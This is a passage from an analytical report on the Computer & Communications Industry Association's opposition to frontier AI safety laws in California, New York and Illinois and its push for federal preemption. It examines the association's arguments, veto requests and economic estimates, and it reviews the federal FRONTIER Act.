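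Industry critics took different positions. Chamber of Progress remained opposed outright. On 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Letter to Governor Newsom on AI Legislation* (2025) had asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised the law for regulating how companies develop AI, but credited it with "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. CCIA, by contrast, saw the lighter treatment of smaller developers as one of the law's main faults.

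### The signing and CCIA's reaction

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a joint statement from the Working Group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. They wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. Their statement weakens the coalition's suggestion that the bill departed from the group's findings, though it does not endorse every clause, and the legislature had dropped the independent audits that matched the group's emphasis on outside evaluation.

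CCIA had commented on the bill in its own name two weeks earlier, on 15 September. Its *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) repeated the association's objections about developer size and downstream changes. It also described SB 53 as focusing on models "deemed to present a 'credible risk'". The law contains no such test, and whether a model is covered depends on compute.

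The day after the signing, Lima-Strong reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress had called on Newsom to veto the bill, but did not cite a letter. CCIA's 15 September statement contains no such request, and no veto letter from the association on SB 53 is known. It published veto requests on other bills that month. On 19 September CCIA (2025) led a coalition asking Newsom to veto AB 1064, a bill restricting children's access to chatbots. TechNet's *AB 56 Bauer Kahan VETO REQUEST* (2025), which CCIA posted on its website, concerned warning labels on social media. CCIA may have asked for a veto of SB 53 privately or in a statement that is no longer easy to find, or Lima-Strong may have treated the association's continued opposition as a call for a veto.

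CCIA's later account fits the second explanation somewhat better. In CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (14 October 2025), Aodhan Downey and his colleague Kyle Sepe wrote that the association had joined a coalition letter against the California bill. They mentioned a veto request only when describing CCIA's work in New York.

The day before, CCIA (2025) had reacted to the signing in a statement on the end of the bill-signing period. CCIA expressed concern about the "cumulative impact" on innovation of SB 53 and AB 853, another AI bill Newsom had signed, and urged him to veto two others. It did not single out any provision of SB 53.

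Downey and Sepe were more specific in the October article. They repeated three of the September letter's objections to the California law, largely in the same words: small companies can build risky models, the law does not release developers from responsibility for models that others substantially modified, and developers should not have to justify redactions. They did not repeat the complaints about quarterly summaries, the 15-day deadline or the right to cure. They mentioned the $1 million penalty only to note that New York's proposed penalties were much heavier.

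## CCIA on frontier AI bills in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. CCIA wrote to the governor in its own name to oppose the bill. In 2026 it did the same in Illinois, where the main dispute was over independent audits, a requirement that California's legislature had dropped from SB 53. Over the same period, CCIA asked Congress for a single national standard, which would make many of these state disputes unnecessary.

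### New York's RAISE Act

On 17 June 2025 CCIA (2025) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Its main complaint, which it had also made against SB 1047, was that developers would be responsible for what other people did with their models. It added that the bill would remove legal protections developers use to manage this risk. Kyle Sepe, its policy manager for the north-eastern states, criticised "sweeping liability rules that punish developers for uses they can't predict or control".

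CCIA thought open models would suffer most, because their developers would face lawsuits over harm they neither caused nor intended. It predicted that many open projects would shut down or leave the state.

In their October comparison of the New York and California bills, Sepe and Aodhan Downey described the duty more narrowly. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to adopt a safety protocol that covered risks from third-party uses, and put safeguards in place to prevent "unreasonable risks of critical harm". On that description, the bill, like SB 1047, would not make a developer automatically liable for misuse. They had a better point when they complained that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard.

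The argument about open models also fits poorly with another of CCIA's complaints, that the bill wrongly concentrated on large developers. If the bill did concentrate on them, the researchers and start-ups CCIA wanted to protect had few or no duties under it. They would lose out mainly if large developers stopped publishing model weights. That could happen, but CCIA gave no evidence of how likely it was.

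Sepe and Downey's comparison of deadlines and penalties was better supported. New York would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. They did not mention that California allows only 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

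CCIA was wrong, however, to present New York's harm threshold as a further burden. It called the threshold "more stringent" because the bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same damage figure but sets the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 50 people. An incident that seriously injured 70 people could therefore count in California but not in New York, unless it also caused more than $1 billion in damage. New York's threshold is more stringent only in that an event must be worse to reach it, which makes the law less burdensome for developers.

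Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that modeled it closely on SB 53, which CCIA had opposed. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CCIA did not get the veto it wanted, but the amendments closed most of the gap in penalties that it had pointed out in October.

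### Illinois and independent audits

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It resembles the California and New York laws, with one large addition: Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

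The law places most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York's amended act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

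CCIA had asked Pritzker on 5 June to veto SB 315. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, objected only to the audits, although CCIA had opposed versions of the bill's safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower rules in California.

Stokes argued that nobody could yet carry out the audits properly, because AI auditors had no widely recognised certification standards, no licensing system and no established oversight body. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", but this helps little if the profession has not agreed on those standards. Stokes warned that without agreed standards, audits could become "process for process's sake", with different auditors reaching inconsistent results.

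This was more moderate than CCIA's earlier position. In October 2025, Sepe and Downey wrote that an independent audit requirement would "create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". They noted that even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI let companies choose internal assessments over external ones. In June 2026, Stokes instead asked Illinois to first study whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether the state should license them.

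She recommended the approach of Virginia, which had directed a state department to study whether independent organisations could assess AI systems against standards meant to prevent injury and property damage. Such assessments would be harder than the audits in Illinois's SB 315, because judging whether an AI system is safe enough requires good measures of safety. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and with its own published framework. If the framework requires the company to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can ask for the test records. The lack of agreed safety metrics is therefore a weaker reason to delay the Illinois audits than to delay a system like the one Virginia is studying.

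Stokes also held up Connecticut's newly enacted SB 5 to Illinois as a model of careful policy, without mentioning that CCIA had sought a veto of it a month earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it on 7 May, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". SB 5 is a broad law, and CCIA could consistently like its approach to verification while opposing the rest.

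Supporters disputed the claim that Illinois had nobody to carry out the audits. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that firms able to do them already existed (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The late start date also gives the market about 18 months from the signing to prepare, though California's legislators had planned to allow more than four years. A legal requirement may itself persuade firms to enter the market, since there is little money in auditing companies that do not have to be audited.

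The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose of audits as confirming that developers comply with their own standards. If a large developer breaks SB 53 by ignoring its framework, California has few ways of finding out unless an employee reports it. An auditor with access to internal records could find such a violation, so CCIA's October claim that audits would not increase safety is too strong. The benefit depends on the framework, however, because a company that promises little can pass every audit, and Stokes's description would fit audits of that kind.

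### The case for one national standard

CCIA's complaint about fragmentation is weaker for frontier AI than for AI regulation in general. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues, by contrast, describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". The laws differ on reporting deadlines, penalties and audits, but a company can generally comply with all three by following the strictest requirements. For instance, reporting every incident within 72 hours also satisfies California's 15-day rule.

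In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that a federal law overriding state AI laws, known as preemption, would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Members of Congress were reportedly considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill at the time. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) divides the total into $561 billion in extra tax revenue and $39 billion in savings on federal contracts.

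For the tax revenue, Wagener started with a forecast from Penn Wharton, the most cautious of four he considered, that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. He phased the gain in over ten years, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.24 trillion. Federal revenue has historically averaged 17.3 per cent of GDP, so:

0.173 × $3,244 billion ≈ $561 billion

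The arithmetic is correct, but Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener's table labels the higher GDP figures "With Federal Preemption" and compares them with a baseline that includes none of the gain. His calculation therefore assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy under state regulation, and attributes the entire expected gain to preemption. In the text, Wagener made the weaker claim that without preemption "most" of the benefits would probably arrive after 2035, but he gave no evidence for that delay. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

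The contracting estimate has a smaller problem. CCIA's own survey found that workers who use AI tools are on average 15 per cent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would increase adoption at professional services firms by 20 per cent, multiplied the two figures to get a 3 per cent productivity gain, and applied this to $1.3 trillion in federal contracts over ten years. That gain is right only if an additional 20 per cent of all workers start using AI. CCIA (2026) says that about two in five US adults already use generative AI at work. If adoption at these firms is similar, a 20 per cent increase would take it from 40 to 48 per cent of workers. The productivity gain would then be 1.2 per cent and the saving about $16 billion. Wagener also cited no study for the assumed 20 per cent increase.

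In another CCIA article, Wagener put the total benefit of preemption at up to $269 billion over a decade, less than half the other estimate. This total included higher procurement savings ($65 billion) but much lower tax revenue (at most $204 billion). The difference shows how heavily the results depend on the assumptions.

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These figures are of little use for judging frontier AI laws in particular, because they cover every aspect of AI and the data predates Newsom's signing of SB 53. Wagener also worried that a contractor might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, but SB 53 requires no such certification.

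Congress had already shown little support for broad preemption in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House issued recommendations to Congress, including a "minimally burdensome national standard".

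CCIA president Schruers said the same day that the framework underscored "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". He asked Congress to work closely with industry experts and warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". He did not mention preemption or state laws in the statement, although CCIA had recently valued preemption at $600 billion.

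### The FRONTIER Act

The first detailed bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, after seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

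The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual independent audit. Developers in the top tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

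The federal bill's spending test partly addresses CCIA's complaint that SB 53 overlooks smaller companies with powerful models. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending falls below California's revenue threshold but would be in the federal bill's middle tier.

In other respects the bill is stricter than the state laws CCIA opposed. It covers help with developing a cyber weapon even when a human directs the work, and it treats unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could reach the $30 million maximum that CCIA had criticised in New York. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

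In return, Section 9 of the July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targeted. States would have kept their power to protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. Trahan's office said this narrowing won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

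On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changed Section 9 to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The change makes the bill much less attractive to CCIA, because its members would have to accept federal audits and daily penalties while states could still add stricter rules.

CCIA's position on the bill is unclear. It was not among the nine organisations quoted in *What They're Saying*, a July collection of praise for the bill from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan. Its absence is weak evidence of its view, because the office chose whom to quote and quoted mainly AI policy and safety groups.

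### The December panel and the 2026 landscape report

Schruers discussed preemption on a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". His main example of conflicting rules came from online safety, where states may require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. Obeying one of these rules makes it harder to obey the other, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no obvious conflict of this kind. Schruers also warned that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most, but the heaviest duties in SB 53 and SB 315 apply only to very large ones.

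The other two panellists wanted states to keep a larger role. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to preempting the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law in the usual way. If Congress did as Butler suggested, states would have less reason to add rules, and floor preemption might produce much of the uniformity Schruers wants, but at the level of the strictest states.

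Schruers said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This went further than Stokes's request for a study because it identified a possible source for the missing standards. Fiefia raised the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, which standards alone would not solve.

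CCIA published its 2026 report on state AI legislation the same day. The report found that nearly every state with a legislative session that year introduced AI bills, according to the summary by Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. CCIA (2025) had reported a similar finding the year before and had also warned of a patchwork of state laws. In the new report, CCIA names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the states most active on AI safety and mentions the Illinois audit requirement. It cautions against broad definitions, complex compliance rules and laws that make developers liable for what users do.

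Stokes called for "targeted, practical safeguards that hold appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct" and for a consistent national approach. CCIA expects more state bills in 2027. One is likely to come from Fiefia, who withdrew a Utah bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.
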